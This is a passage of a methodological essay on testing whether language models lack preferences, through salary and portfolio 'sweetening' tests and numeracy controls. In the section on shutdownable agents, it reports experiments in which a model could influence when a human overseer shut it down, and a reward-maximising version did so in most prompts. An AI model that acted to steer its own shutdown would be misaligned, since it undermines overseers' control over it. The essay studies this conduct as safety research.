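That estimate doesn't fit the contradictions in the same data. An error rate of 13% should produce conflicting answers on about 23% of pairs, but ChatGPT gave them on 39%. By the equation above, that requires an error rate of about 27%. The attenuation factor would be 0.74 using Li's estimate and 0.47 using the contradictions. The assumption that every pair has the same error rate is probably wrong. If ChatGPT contradicts itself mostly on poems of similar quality, it would give many conflicting answers without changing the overall ranking much.

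Those contradictions may not be errors. Li's estimated error rates were between 20% and 50% for paragraphs of random or invented words, where there is little reason to prefer either text, and mostly below 20% for meaningful texts. The method assumes that every pair has a winner, so it counts a lack of preference as error. An experimenter can't use it on accounting and clowning, because the test is meant to find the reason for the lack of preference. Chawla and colleagues offer another reason for caution, since a model that switches between several consistent rankings would also contradict itself without misreading anything.

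The method could work better on two versions of the same job if the experimenter has good reason to think the model prefers one but doesn't know which. When the versions differ only in salary, the higher salary is the right answer, so the method isn't needed.

ChatGPT seems to have made mostly the same errors each time Li ran the poem comparisons, perhaps because Li set the temperature to only 0.1. Three runs gave conflict rates of 39.01%, 38.95% and 39.03%. With 4,950 pairs, independent errors would typically make the rate vary by about 0.7 percentage points between runs. Changing the prompt altered the estimated error rates by more than a third on average, so an error rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

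### Patterns that different errors leave

An average share can't always show which error occurred, but different errors should affect the share differently under other salary changes. The table shows how accounting's share might change from an even split at $50,000.

| What happens | $250 cut | $250 raise | Much larger raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, read correctly | Falls | Rises | Rises more |
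| Small changes missed | No change | No change | Rises |
| Small changes read backwards | Rises | Falls | Depends on the digits |
| Round numbers favored | Falls more than expected | Little change, or falls | Usually rises |
| Preferential gap | No change | No change | May rise |

Of the number errors, a missed increase looks most like a preference gap. In both cases, the share of choices going to the sweetened option stays flat for small raises and may rise once the raise is large enough. Testing a cut as well as a raise doesn't distinguish the two, because a model that can't register a $250 raise will probably miss a $250 cut too.

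Backward readings are easier to notice if they affect every trial, because the share then moves in the wrong direction. They may depend more on how the experimenter writes the numbers than on the size of the raise. A model that ranks 9.11 above 9.9 might find a job less attractive when its hourly pay rises from $9.11 to $9.9, yet respond normally to a smaller raise from $9.11 to $9.15. If an experimenter averages over many salaries, backward readings can cancel correct ones and leave the share flat. The results for individual salaries would then vary more than expected by chance.

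A jump at a token boundary would appear as a sudden change in the model's choices between two neighboring salaries, with little change on either side. If a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, the first token of a five-digit salary without a comma changes every $100, for example between 50099 and 50100. With a comma, it changes every $1,000, for example between 50,999 and 51,000. If adding a comma moves the jump, tokenization is the likely cause, because a real threshold in the model's preferences should stay at the same salary. Such jumps in job choices are so far only a prediction.

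A sudden change could also come from a reference point, like the average test score in Hsee and colleagues' example. A model might treat salaries above $50,000 as good and those below it as bad. That threshold would reflect how the model values salaries rather than a reading error, so changing the punctuation shouldn't move it.

Suppose a model favors round numbers, and the accounting salary rises from $50,000 to $50,250. Suppose also that the extra money adds 0.5 points to the model's score for accounting and the loss of the round number subtracts 0.5. The effects cancel, and accounting's share stays at 50%. But a cut to $49,750 loses both the money and the round number, so the share falls to about 27%. An experimenter who tested only the raise would see an apparent preference gap, while one who tested only the cut would overestimate the effect of $250 on the model's choices.

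If a model favors long numbers, the effect would be the opposite whenever a raise adds a digit. Going from $999 to $1,000 would increase the share by more than the extra dollar is worth to the model, but going from $1,000 to $1,001 would not. Writing one salary as $50,250.00 and the other as $50,000 could have a similar effect, even though the extra zeros add no money.

### Errors that hide a real gap

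Number errors can also make a model with a real gap look indifferent. Suppose a model has no preference between accounting and clowning, and no raise below $5,000 would create one. A $10,000 raise would increase accounting's share of choices from 0.50 to 0.90. If the model misreads a $250 raise as $10,000 in one trial out of four, accounting's share rises to 0.60. The experimenter would conclude that the $250 raise created a preference and that the model had been indifferent.

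This can happen even when the model reads the exact amount correctly. The extra digit in $1,000, or a new first token, might make the job look better by more than the extra money justifies, so that a small sweetener has a large effect on the choice. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If the model mistakes the raise for a large increase as often as for an equally large cut, it still chooses that job half the time, and the experimenter correctly reports a gap for the wrong reason.

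More trials make this problem worse. They help reveal indifference in a model that misses some increases but still registers more than it reverses. If a misread increase hides a gap, however, they make the false shift more convincing. In the example, about 190 trials would give the experimenter an 80% chance of finding a significant shift from 0.50 to 0.60 and therefore reaching the wrong conclusion.

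Testing several sweeteners makes a false gap more likely and a missed gap less likely, because a single failed sweetener is enough for a gap on Thornley's definition. Suppose an experimenter tests ten sweeteners on an indifferent model that reads every number correctly, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The chance of detecting all ten is about 11%, so an experimenter who treated any nonsignificant result as a failed sweetener would report a gap about 89% of the time. Under the same rule, number errors could hide a real gap only by making all ten sweeteners appear to work.

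## What experiments with graded options have found

A series of options, each slightly better than the last, works as several sweetening tests in a row. Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 such series, which they call ladders, and compared every step with the same fixed alternatives. Few steps differ by a number, so the results show how models respond to improvements with little or nothing to misread.

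### Ladders of improving outcomes

Each ladder has seven steps. The fourth is an outcome from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used to estimate models' utilities, and the other six make it better or worse in one respect. One ladder that Ajayi and colleagues show in full is built around "A human is happy for ten minutes." The duration stays at ten minutes, while the feeling ranges from a faint flicker of contentment at the lowest step to a happiness more intense than any before at the highest.

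Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations and was told to vary quality or magnitude, so it could replace a poor-quality generator with an excellent one, but not one generator with five. Ajayi and colleagues also excluded outcomes that could vary only in quantity. These included 17 statements offering from $1 to $100 million to use freely, which would have made a numerical ladder if put in order. Thirty of the remaining ladders concern personal finances or the economy, so some may include figures, but most steps are verbal.

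GPT-5.5 then checked 146 draft ladders in three ways. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to pick the better of two steps at least 95% of the time and put all seven steps in the intended order. It also judged whether each step changed only the intended property. This last check was lenient, because only nine ladders passed it cleanly and 22 failed, but Ajayi and colleagues also accepted the 115 inconclusive ones. GPT-5.5 can therefore order the 100 ladders that passed all three checks, but some of their steps may change more than the intended property.

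The experiment covered 16 configurations, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average, excluding GLM-4.5 Base, which has not been trained to be a chat assistant.

The models also compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death, in 20 trials per pair. For each ladder and alternative, the share of trials in which the model chose each of the seven steps forms a curve, so each configuration produced 3,000 curves. A curve passes if the share never falls from one step to the next.

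On average, only 59.5% of the curves passed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1%, and GLM-4.5 Base did worst, at 10.1%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 54.1%, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B 60.0%.

When GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between each step of the happiness ladder and saving the alligator, it chose "A human is happy for ten minutes" less often than mild, low-key happiness, and the most intense happiness less often than the step below it. The wording may explain the first drop, because the fourth step is the original seven-word sentence, while Opus 4.6 wrote longer descriptions for the steps around it.

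### Drops without number errors

The models may have misjudged which step was better. The difference between 97.3% and 59.5% doesn't rule this out, because much of it comes from the stricter standard for curves, where one drop anywhere is a failure. By a similarly strict standard, the models did no better when comparing steps side by side, answering all 42 questions about a ladder correctly in only 54% of cases.

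GPT-5.4 provides better evidence. Without reasoning, it ranked 70 of the 100 ladders without error, yet 58.7% of its curves had a drop. Even if every curve from the other 30 ladders had a drop, at least 28.7% of all its curves must have dropped on ladders it ranked perfectly.

So a model can recognize an improvement when it compares the two versions side by side, yet respond to it irregularly when the improved option is compared with something else. This happens even when the improvement contains no number, so number errors can't be the only cause of irregular responses. The ladders don't show that number errors are rare, though, because Ajayi and colleagues removed the outcomes where such errors were most likely.

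### Sampling noise and near ties

Ajayi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of incoherent values. In their view, a model contradicts itself if it prefers a ladder option to saving the alligator, prefers a better option to that ladder option, and yet prefers saving the alligator to the better option. But a drop shows this contradiction only if the share of choices for the ladder option falls from above one half to below it. A fall from 80% to 60% also fails the test, although the model still usually chooses the ladder option.

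The seven-step criterion is also very sensitive to chance. One of the paper's example passing curves has shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If the 20 trials at each step were independent, a model with those true probabilities would pass only about 40% of the time. A model with a real preferential gap, whose true share stayed at 50% at every step, would pass about once in 550 attempts. The criterion would therefore classify almost every such gap as incoherence.

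The trials ran at temperature 0 and were far from independent, so sampling noise probably explains much less than this calculation suggests. Ajayi and colleagues note that most shares were close to 0 or 1, and conclude that the models made decisive choices that were inconsistent with one another.

At temperature 0, almost any choice looks decisive. Suppose a model's score for the ladder option is 0.1 points above the alternative's at one step and 0.1 below it at the next. The option's share would fall from 52.5% to 47.5% at temperature 1, but from 100% to 0% at temperature 0. When the options are nearly tied, a trivial effect of wording could look like a complete reversal.

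They also argue that noise would affect all topics equally, whereas the pass rate without reasoning ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. This isn't convincing, because those topics have only three and four ladders. There is also no reason to expect noise to affect topics equally, since a drop is likely only when the choice is close. If an alternative is much better than all seven steps, the model chooses it every time, and the flat curve passes.

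The paper defines several checks that could separate noise from real reversals, such as counting the drops too large to be chance, but doesn't report their results. Its other measures suggest that the models mostly responded in the right direction. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rose or only fell explained 93% of the variation in shares. A step's position on its ladder also helped predict held-out choices in 95.1% of ladder-model combinations.

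The 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base is probably not comparable with the other scores, because Ajayi and colleagues calculated its shares from token probabilities instead of counting answers. Probabilities almost never tie exactly, so even a tiny decrease would make a curve fail. Without this model, the average pass rate is 62.8%.

Flat curves cause the opposite problem. A model that always chose the fixed alternative would pass every time without responding to any improvement. For Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves passed but only 58.0% had a statistically significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one.

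A flat curve suggests a preferential gap only if it stays near one half. A curve that is flat at 0% or 100% reflects a preference too strong for any of the improvements to overturn. At temperature 0, a model can also produce a flat curve near one half by always giving the same letter. Ajayi and colleagues don't report how many curves stayed near one half, so the number of gaps can't be calculated from their pass rates.

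### The effect of reasoning

Six models ran with reasoning both off and on. The table gives the percentage of curves without a drop and the percentage with a significant upward trend.

| Model | No drop, reasoning off | No drop, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
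| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning helped the three GPT-5.4 models most, and the smallest of them did better with reasoning than the largest did without it. Opus 4.6 and Nemotron improved slightly, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid got worse. Reasoning also made Opus 4.6, Nemotron and GLM-4.5 Hybrid slightly less accurate when they compared steps of the same ladder.

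Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model use values it already has. But reasoning also reduced the proportion of curves that clearly rose in all six models, which suggests a less favorable explanation for part of the gain. Reasoning may have made the models firmer in choosing between two outcomes, so that their curves had fewer drops but also fewer rises. If so, an experimenter who turns reasoning on to avoid number errors might find that a small sweetener has less effect, even on a model that reads it correctly.

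### Options described in numbers

Each of Buchanan and Foster's portfolios consists of two percentages, an expected return and a standard deviation. Models seem to do better on these portfolios than on verbal ladders, whereas they should do worse if number errors caused most irregular responses.

Buchanan and Foster found that all 12 models favored a clearly better portfolio. They also counted how often each of the seven open models picked the same position in both orders, meaning that the order decided its choice.

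| Type of choice | Choices decided by order | Average score gap after correction for order |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better in both respects | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return but higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Portfolios about equally good | 42% | 1.8 |

The order of the portfolios decided none of the 1,260 choices where one was better in both respects, but it decided 42% of the choices where the two were about equally good. Order may therefore still affect a sweetening test even if a model chooses accurately between clearly unequal options, because the test starts with options that are about equally good.

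In one part of the study, Buchanan and Foster gradually changed a portfolio from worse than a fixed reference to better than it, and checked whether the model's preference switched along the way. It did on every path they scored, for all 12 models. When models compared three portfolios in pairs, their rankings were consistent at least 95% of the time, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku at 85.7%.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. Its portfolio rankings were consistent 99.4% of the time, but only 60.0% of its ladder curves passed. The standards differ, since a gradual path needs only one score on each side of a tie and could pass despite several drops. Buchanan and Foster also corrected the scores for order, while Ajayi and colleagues counted answers. Still, the results don't suggest that numbers as simple as whole percentages are the main problem.

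Irrelevant features still affected the choices. Adding a clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position also explains this effect, because models with strong position effects tended to react most to the added portfolio. But Gemma 2 9B reacted strongly even though it had one of the weakest position effects.

The layout of the question also mattered. When Buchanan and Foster replaced full sentences with a compact table, their estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's aversion to risk fell to about a sixtieth of its original value. The model still always favored a portfolio that was better in both respects. It seems to have read the numbers correctly in both layouts but weighted them very differently.

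The position effect grew in all four models that Buchanan and Foster asked to explain their reasoning before choosing, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction. This is another reason not to treat reasoning as a general remedy for irregular choices.

### The predicted effect of a one-point increase

Buchanan and Foster didn't run a sweetening test, but their estimates predict how one would turn out. They fitted each model's choices with the utility function

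V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures aversion to risk. The gap between the scores of two portfolios is κ times the difference in V, so κ measures how strongly utility affects the choice.

Suppose a model is equally likely to choose either of two portfolios, and the return on one rises from 10% to 11% while its risk stays the same. V then rises by 1 − 21β. For Llama 3.1 8B, β is 0.0091 and κ is 0.039, so the score rises by about 0.031 and the share by less than one percentage point. The table gives the predictions for four models at temperature 1, without a position effect. The last column is the number of independent trials needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change, if the experimenter knows that the original share was one half.

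| Model | Share after the increase | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.3% | About 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.3% | About 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.6% | About 1,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | About 32,000 |

All four models scored perfectly when one portfolio was better in both respects. Yet a test with 20 trials would probably detect the increase in Gemma 4 and almost certainly miss it in Llama 3.1 8B. An experimenter might then report that Gemma is indifferent and Llama has a preferential gap, although the formula makes both indifferent. These predictions come from a fitted curve, which could be wrong for a change as small as one point.

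Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B toward a preference that gives almost no weight to risk. On portfolios it hadn't seen in training, the new model's κ was about 1.0, so the same one-point increase should raise the share to about 73%. The tokenizer presumably stayed the same, so the way it splits numbers can't have prevented the original model from responding more strongly. The training may have taught the model to read the percentages more precisely, to give them more weight, or both.

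### Dollar values that don't fit together

An experimenter can ask a model what each option is worth instead of offering a choice. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers agree with each other in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

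For example, a model's answers might put the most the person would pay at $500 for flight X and $560 for flight Y. If X costs $400 and Y costs $420, the person gains $100 from X and $140 from Y. The price of Y could therefore rise by $40 before the person became indifferent. If the model's answer is $10 when asked directly for that increase, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions of this kind, 15 times each, and made 48 such comparisons per model. The two methods disagreed by more than chance in 42% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B, the most consistent model, and in 88% for Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, the two methods favored different items in between one and six of the comparisons.

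They also found the dollar values that best fit all of a model's answers. For flights, which averaged about $370, the typical remaining error ranged from $7.70 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to $18.40 for Qwen 3.6 27B. A 1% sweetener would be about $3.70, and even the smallest error is about twice that. An experimenter therefore couldn't use the stated values to find two flights balanced closely enough to test a 1% change. Relative to price, the errors were about as large for apartments and much larger for hotels, at 19% to 45%.

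The values of small improvements may not add up to the value of a large one, either. Ford and colleagues took four gradual changes in a single feature and asked models about each one both directly and in stages. For every model, the sum of the stages was further from the direct answer with eight or 16 stages than with two. Because the study used only four changes, this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

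Number errors could contribute to all of these disagreements, because the models had to consider listed prices and write a dollar amount. But framing alone can change stated values, as it does in people. Ford and colleagues' main analysis has no separate numeracy check to distinguish these explanations. The answers also concern the preferences of a described person, which may differ from the model's own.

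### A trained lack of preference

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained a model to have the kind of preferences that Thornley, a co-author, wants in an AI agent. Such an agent chooses randomly between a short and a long run, but takes the best outcome available for the length it chose.

The language-model experiment used Llama 3.2 3B. Each prompt described a grid with two coins and a button. The model had time to reach only the less valuable coin unless it pressed the button, which gave it enough time to reach the more valuable one. The model chose among five courses of action, such as pressing the button and collecting the coin with value 4.

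During training, the model faced the same prompt 32 times in a row without seeing its earlier choices. Its reward in round *i* was

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length, *k* is the number of available lengths, *c* is the value of the coin it collected, and *m* is the most it could have collected for that length. Here *k* was 2 and λ was 0.8. In the second round, repeating the first choice of length multiplies the reward by about 0.89, and switching multiplies it by about 1.12. The model can't remember what it chose, so it can't deliberately alternate. It earns the most by choosing each length about half the time.

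Dividing by *m* also removes any reward for sensitivity to a sweetener. Collecting the best coin on the long run gives *c*/*m* = 1 whether that coin is worth 4 or 5, so a more valuable coin gives the model no reason to choose the long run more often.

Cullen and colleagues used coins worth up to 25 in training and 30 to 55 in testing. The trained model always took the best coin for the length it had chosen, so its usefulness score was 1.0. In the published counts for 1,000 test prompts, it chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564. A version that simply earned the value of its coin chose the long run every time.

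The measure of neutrality is 0 if a model always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses both equally often. The trained model averaged 0.966, the score a constant split of about 39% to 61% would give. By Thornley's definitions, the model therefore lacks a preference between the two lengths.

The task may not have required the model to compare any amounts, although these scores seem to be what an experimenter would want from a sweetening test with a numeracy control: a lack of preference in a model that uses the numbers correctly. On the short run, the model could reach only one coin. On the long run, the prompt stated which coin the button would let it reach, and this was always the more valuable one. The model could find the right answer by matching the number in the prompt to one of the options, without using the fact that 55 is more than 54.

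Some indirect evidence suggests that the lack of preference persists as the amounts change. The difference between the coins ranged from 1 to 25 across the test prompts. Neutrality averaged 0.966, so at most about 12% of prompts can have had a split at least as lopsided as 80% to 20%. But Cullen and colleagues don't report whether the share of long runs rose with the value of the coin, so a smaller response could have gone unnoticed.

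They also tested the model on choices involving probabilities. In their example, it could leave a human overseer alone or influence when the overseer shut it down. Influencing the overseer raised the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, but lowered the number it would get whether shutdown came early or late. An agent with the preferences Thornley wants would always leave the overseer alone. The trained model influenced the overseer in 47% of 100 prompts, compared with 91% for the version rewarded with the value of its coin.

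That is a large reduction, but a model choosing at random would score close to 47%. Training may have made the model more random in general instead of teaching it to compare the coins separately for each time of shutdown. The version that influenced the overseer 91% of the time didn't need to calculate anything either, because the option's text said it would maximize expected value.

### The missing numeracy control

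None of these four studies both ran a numerical sweetening test on a model's untrained preferences and separately checked that the model could read the numbers. Ajayi and colleagues came close to this design but excluded the sums of money. Cullen and colleagues used numbers, but trained the model to lack a preference and rewarded it for ignoring differences in value between the two lengths.

Buchanan and Foster had most of what such a test needs. Their options were numerical, their main results came from models without special training, and they checked that each model favored a clearly better portfolio. But they didn't slightly improve one side of a balanced pair or ask the models factual questions about the percentages. They could read the scores directly for their seven open models, so four prompts would be enough to measure a sweetener's effect on one pair, with the options shown in both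 orders before and after the improvement.

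## Testing numeracy separately

To add the missing control, an experimenter has to test how the model handles the numbers as well as which job it chooses. There are at least six ways to do this, from asking the model to compare two numbers without any context to nearly repeating the preference test. The closer a numeracy test is to the preference test, the better evidence it gives about the choice, but the harder its failures are to interpret.

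Suppose the preference prompt is: "Option A is a job as an accountant that pays $50,250 a year. Option B is a job as a clown that pays $45,000 a year. Choose the job you prefer and reply with A or B only." The table gives a sample question for each probe but omits the instruction to reply with one letter.

| Probe | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number comparison | Which number is larger? A: 50,000. B: 50,250. | B |
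| Option-text question | Option A is a job as a clown that pays $50,250 a year. Option B is a job as an accountant that pays $50,000 a year. Which option states the higher salary? | A |
| Dominance check | Option A is a job as an accountant that pays $50,000 a year. Option B is a job as an accountant that pays $50,250 a year. Which job do you prefer? | B |
| Reference question | A job as an accountant pays $50,250 a year. Is that more than $50,125? A: Yes. B: No. | A |
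| Control pair | Option A is a job as an accountant that pays $50,250 a year. Option B is a job as an accountant that pays fifty thousand dollars a year. Which job do you prefer? | A, more often than before the raise |
| Hidden-state probe | The preference prompt itself, with no added question | A higher predicted salary for $50,250 than for $50,000 |

### What each probe measures

Comparing bare numbers is the easiest task. The experimenter puts the larger number first in half of the trials and counts the right answers. If a model gets all 20 trials right, its true accuracy is at least 86% with 95% confidence, so the attenuation factor is at least 0.72. With 40 right out of 40, these bounds rise to 93% and 0.86. These figures assume independent trials, so at temperature 0 the experimenter has to vary the labels and wording instead of repeating one prompt.

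A pass is weak evidence because almost any model should manage it. Yuchi and colleagues found no errors when both numbers used the same notation. A failure is more useful, because a model that can't rank 50,000 and 50,250 side by side is unlikely to register the raise in a longer prompt about two jobs, although its hidden states may still encode the difference.

In the option-text question, the model must find each salary in a sentence and match it to the right job. Accountants usually earn more than clowns, so a model could name the accounting job without reading either figure. The experimenter should give the clown the higher salary in half of the trials and score the two halves separately. A model that is always right when the accountant earns more and always wrong when the clown earns more is answering from the job titles.

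The salaries in this question should be $50,000 and $50,250, because a model that can tell $50,250 from the clown's original $45,000 may still be unable to tell it from $50,000. If a model ranks the bare numbers correctly but gets this question wrong, it probably has trouble finding the figures or connecting them with the jobs.

In the dominance check, the experimenter prompts the model for a preference instead of a fact. The score is the share of trials in which the model chooses the higher salary, with the options presented in both orders. Thornley's definition of a sweetening requires a high share. Buchanan and Foster used a more lenient score for their portfolios, since a model passed whenever it was more likely to choose the better portfolio than the worse one. A model that chose the better portfolio 51% of the time would pass without choosing it reliably in Thornley's sense, so an experimenter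 should report the share itself.

A model can fail the dominance check because it misreads the salaries, gives no weight to pay, or treats the higher offer as suspicious. The experimenter doesn't need to know which, because in all three cases the extra $250 isn't a sweetening for that model.

Like the preference prompt, the reference question includes only one of the two accounting salaries. The experimenter sets the reference halfway between them, at $50,125, and asks about each salary in a separate conversation whether it is higher. The right answer is yes for $50,250 and no for $50,000, so a model that always outputs yes scores 50%. The clown's salary of $45,000 would not work as a reference because both accounting salaries exceed it.

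A model that passes the numeracy test can judge a single salary accurately when the prompt gives a figure to compare it with. The preference prompt gives no such figure, so the model may judge the salary less precisely in that setting. A test closer to the preference prompt would include both jobs and ask whether accounting pays at least $5,125 more than clowning. But this requires subtraction, so a model could fail even if it read both salaries correctly.

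The control pair is a complete sweetening test on two options that are equally good by design. In the first round, the model chooses between an accounting job at "$50,000 a year" and the same job at "fifty thousand dollars a year". In the second round, the first salary rises to $50,250. A model shouldn't have a preferential gap between two descriptions of the same job, so if its choice share doesn't move over enough trials, it either failed to register the raise or gave it no weight.

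The different wording makes this a harder test than the dominance check, where the options differ only in a few digits and a model may notice the difference for that reason. But different wording can also cause errors, as mixed notations did for Yuchi and colleagues. An experimenter can start with a milder change that keeps the digits, such as "$50,000 a year" against "a yearly salary of $50,000", and later write the number in words. The first round reveals any preference for one wording. Each wording should then receive the raise in half of the second-round trials.

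With an open-weight model, the experimenter can check whether the hidden states encode the salary just before the model chooses. The experimenter writes a few hundred copies of the preference prompt that differ only in the accounting salary, say from $40,000 to $60,000, and fits a linear regression to predict the salary from the hidden state at the last token before the answer. The experimenter picks the best layer using one set of held-out prompts and tests it on another. The score is how often, for two prompts with salaries $250 apart, the regression predicts a higher salary for the prompt with the higher one.

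The regression should be trained on the preference prompts themselves, because probes of this kind transfer badly. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a regression on ordinary numbers and tested it on scientific notation, it explained 56% of the variation in size. One trained on scientific notation and tested on ordinary numbers explained 34%, and one trained on both notations explained more than 99%. If a regression trained on the preference prompts still fails, that may mean only that the model encodes the salary in a form that a linear regression can't find.

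### Matching the preference test

A numeracy probe is good evidence about a choice only if the model answers both under the same conditions. Llama 3.1 8B's errors on decimals depended on both the pair of numbers and the prompt format, so the probe should keep the exact salaries, including any commas and dollar signs, and as much of the surrounding text as possible.

Models can also make more errors when the input is longer. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, four models made no errors when asked which of two items came higher in a ranking of 100. When the ranking had 200 items, three of the four made errors, and the weakest was right 80% of the time. A short probe can therefore overstate how well a model reads a long job description.

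The answer format can change a model's choices as well as its accuracy. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave four models a series of economic games. Making the models choose from a list instead of writing their own answers changed the results in about half the games. In a separate budgeting task, it also made the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B less consistent. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that models' ratings of tasks differed between free-form and structured answers. If the preference test requires a single-letter answer, a numeracy probe that allows a written explanation measures a different ability.

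One extra answer option can lower a model's score. In some questions in *Preference Reasoning*, the answer followed from a chain of stated preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all of these right when it could answer freely, but only 33% when it was given a list of options that included "not enough information to decide". A numeracy probe that allows "equal" or "can't tell" when the preference test doesn't could therefore underestimate how well a model handles numbers during the test.

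Some models also give answers other than the permitted letters. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. The experimenter should treat such answers the same way in the probe and the preference test. Dropping them from one and counting them as wrong in the other would create a difference in accuracy unrelated to the salaries.

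A probe at temperature 0 can hide errors that would appear at temperature 1. If the right letter scores one point higher than the wrong one, the model is right every time at temperature 0 but only 73% of the time at temperature 1. The attenuation factor would be 1 at temperature 0 and 0.46 at temperature 1. Of the 12 published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three used temperature 0 and five used temperature 1, so one study's accuracy figures may not apply to another study's choices.

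Temperature doesn't explain every failure, though. In *Preference Reasoning*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B answered 60 comparisons that the stated preferences didn't settle. Neither model ever said that a comparison was undecidable, at temperature 0 or 1.

Reasoning mode probably matters more, since some models in Kelly and colleagues' tests did far worse with little or no reasoning. A model that passes a probe with reasoning on may fail the same probe when it has to reply immediately, as in most preference tests.

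### Why the probe needs its own conversation

If an experimenter asks which salary is higher and then, in the same conversation, which job the model prefers, the first question draws attention to pay, and the model's answer to it is still in the context when the model chooses a job.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much an earlier answer affects a later one. For each of 120 subjects, Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Each conversation contained one question with "Yes" or "No" filled in as the model's answer, followed by another question about the same subject. Changing the filled-in answer shifted the second answer in all 22 open-weight models tested, although nothing in the prompt asked for consistency.

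An earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others. In one Qwen3 model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the sign of the internal mechanism behind this effect. An experimenter therefore couldn't run the probe first and correct the later choices by a fixed amount. Armstrong didn't test salaries or choices between jobs, but a model that has just answered "A" to a question about pay could plausibly favor either the letter A or the better-paid job.

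Just showing a model the questions can have an effect. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 fast systems and a reasoning model, GPT-6.1, on situations from simulated households, customer service and other settings. Most of the fast systems return a probability for each option without writing any text. In each situation, the system chose the next action and separately answered factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked.

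When Li and colleagues listed the factual questions before the decision, without answers, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points for most systems and by 5.4 for one. Some of these increases could have been due to chance. But a small sweetener may change how often a system picks an option by only a few percentage points, so a reminder about salaries could have as large an effect as a raise.

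Using separate conversations also puts only one probe in each prompt. Wang and colleagues asked models for 25 budget decisions, either one at a time or all in a single prompt. The single prompt made the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B less consistent, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did about equally well either way.

The probes and the preference test should run at about the same time, because companies can change a hosted model without changing its name. Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 decisions with JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, five days after the main run. JEV gave the same answer 96.3% of the time. Randomly mixing the two kinds of prompt in one run would keep a change in the model from affecting only one kind.

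### Checks in earlier experiments

Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that nearly all had no questions to test whether the model understood the task. They suggest that the researchers considered their tasks too simple to need any.

*Preference Reasoning* comes closer to the design that a sweetening test needs, because it includes comparisons with and without an answer. Each model read a person's ranking of 50 items and compared pairs of bundles made from those items. In some pairs, every item in one bundle had a match in the other that ranked at least as high, so the ranking settled which bundle was better. In the other pairs, neither bundle was better item by item.

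The models were right on 85% to 100% of the comparisons that the ranking settled, but when the ranking did not settle a comparison, they recognized this at most 20% of the time. On these unsettled comparisons, they usually chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had 20. The matched questions make it unlikely that the models simply misread the ranking.

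A second task from the same study shows the value of such a control most clearly. The models saw only a set of pairwise preferences and had to work out whether a person preferred one item to another by finding a chain of preferences connecting the two. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B usually recognized when no chain existed, but they also missed many chains that did exist because they stopped searching too early. Without the matched questions, these two models would have seemed good at recognizing incomparable items, when part of their success came from ending the search early.

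In a 2026 experiment, models chose between two gambles and, in separate calls, set a selling price for each. In 28 pairs, one gamble offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize. Another eight pairs were dominance checks, in which one gamble was simply better. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 each answered at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

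With the main prompt format, the choices and prices for the 28 pairs disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. They rarely disagreed on the eight dominance checks, so the models could compare at least some gambles. But they may have made number errors on the 28 pairs, because a rough reading of the numbers is enough to spot a gamble that is better outright, while comparing two gambles of nearly equal value requires a precise one.

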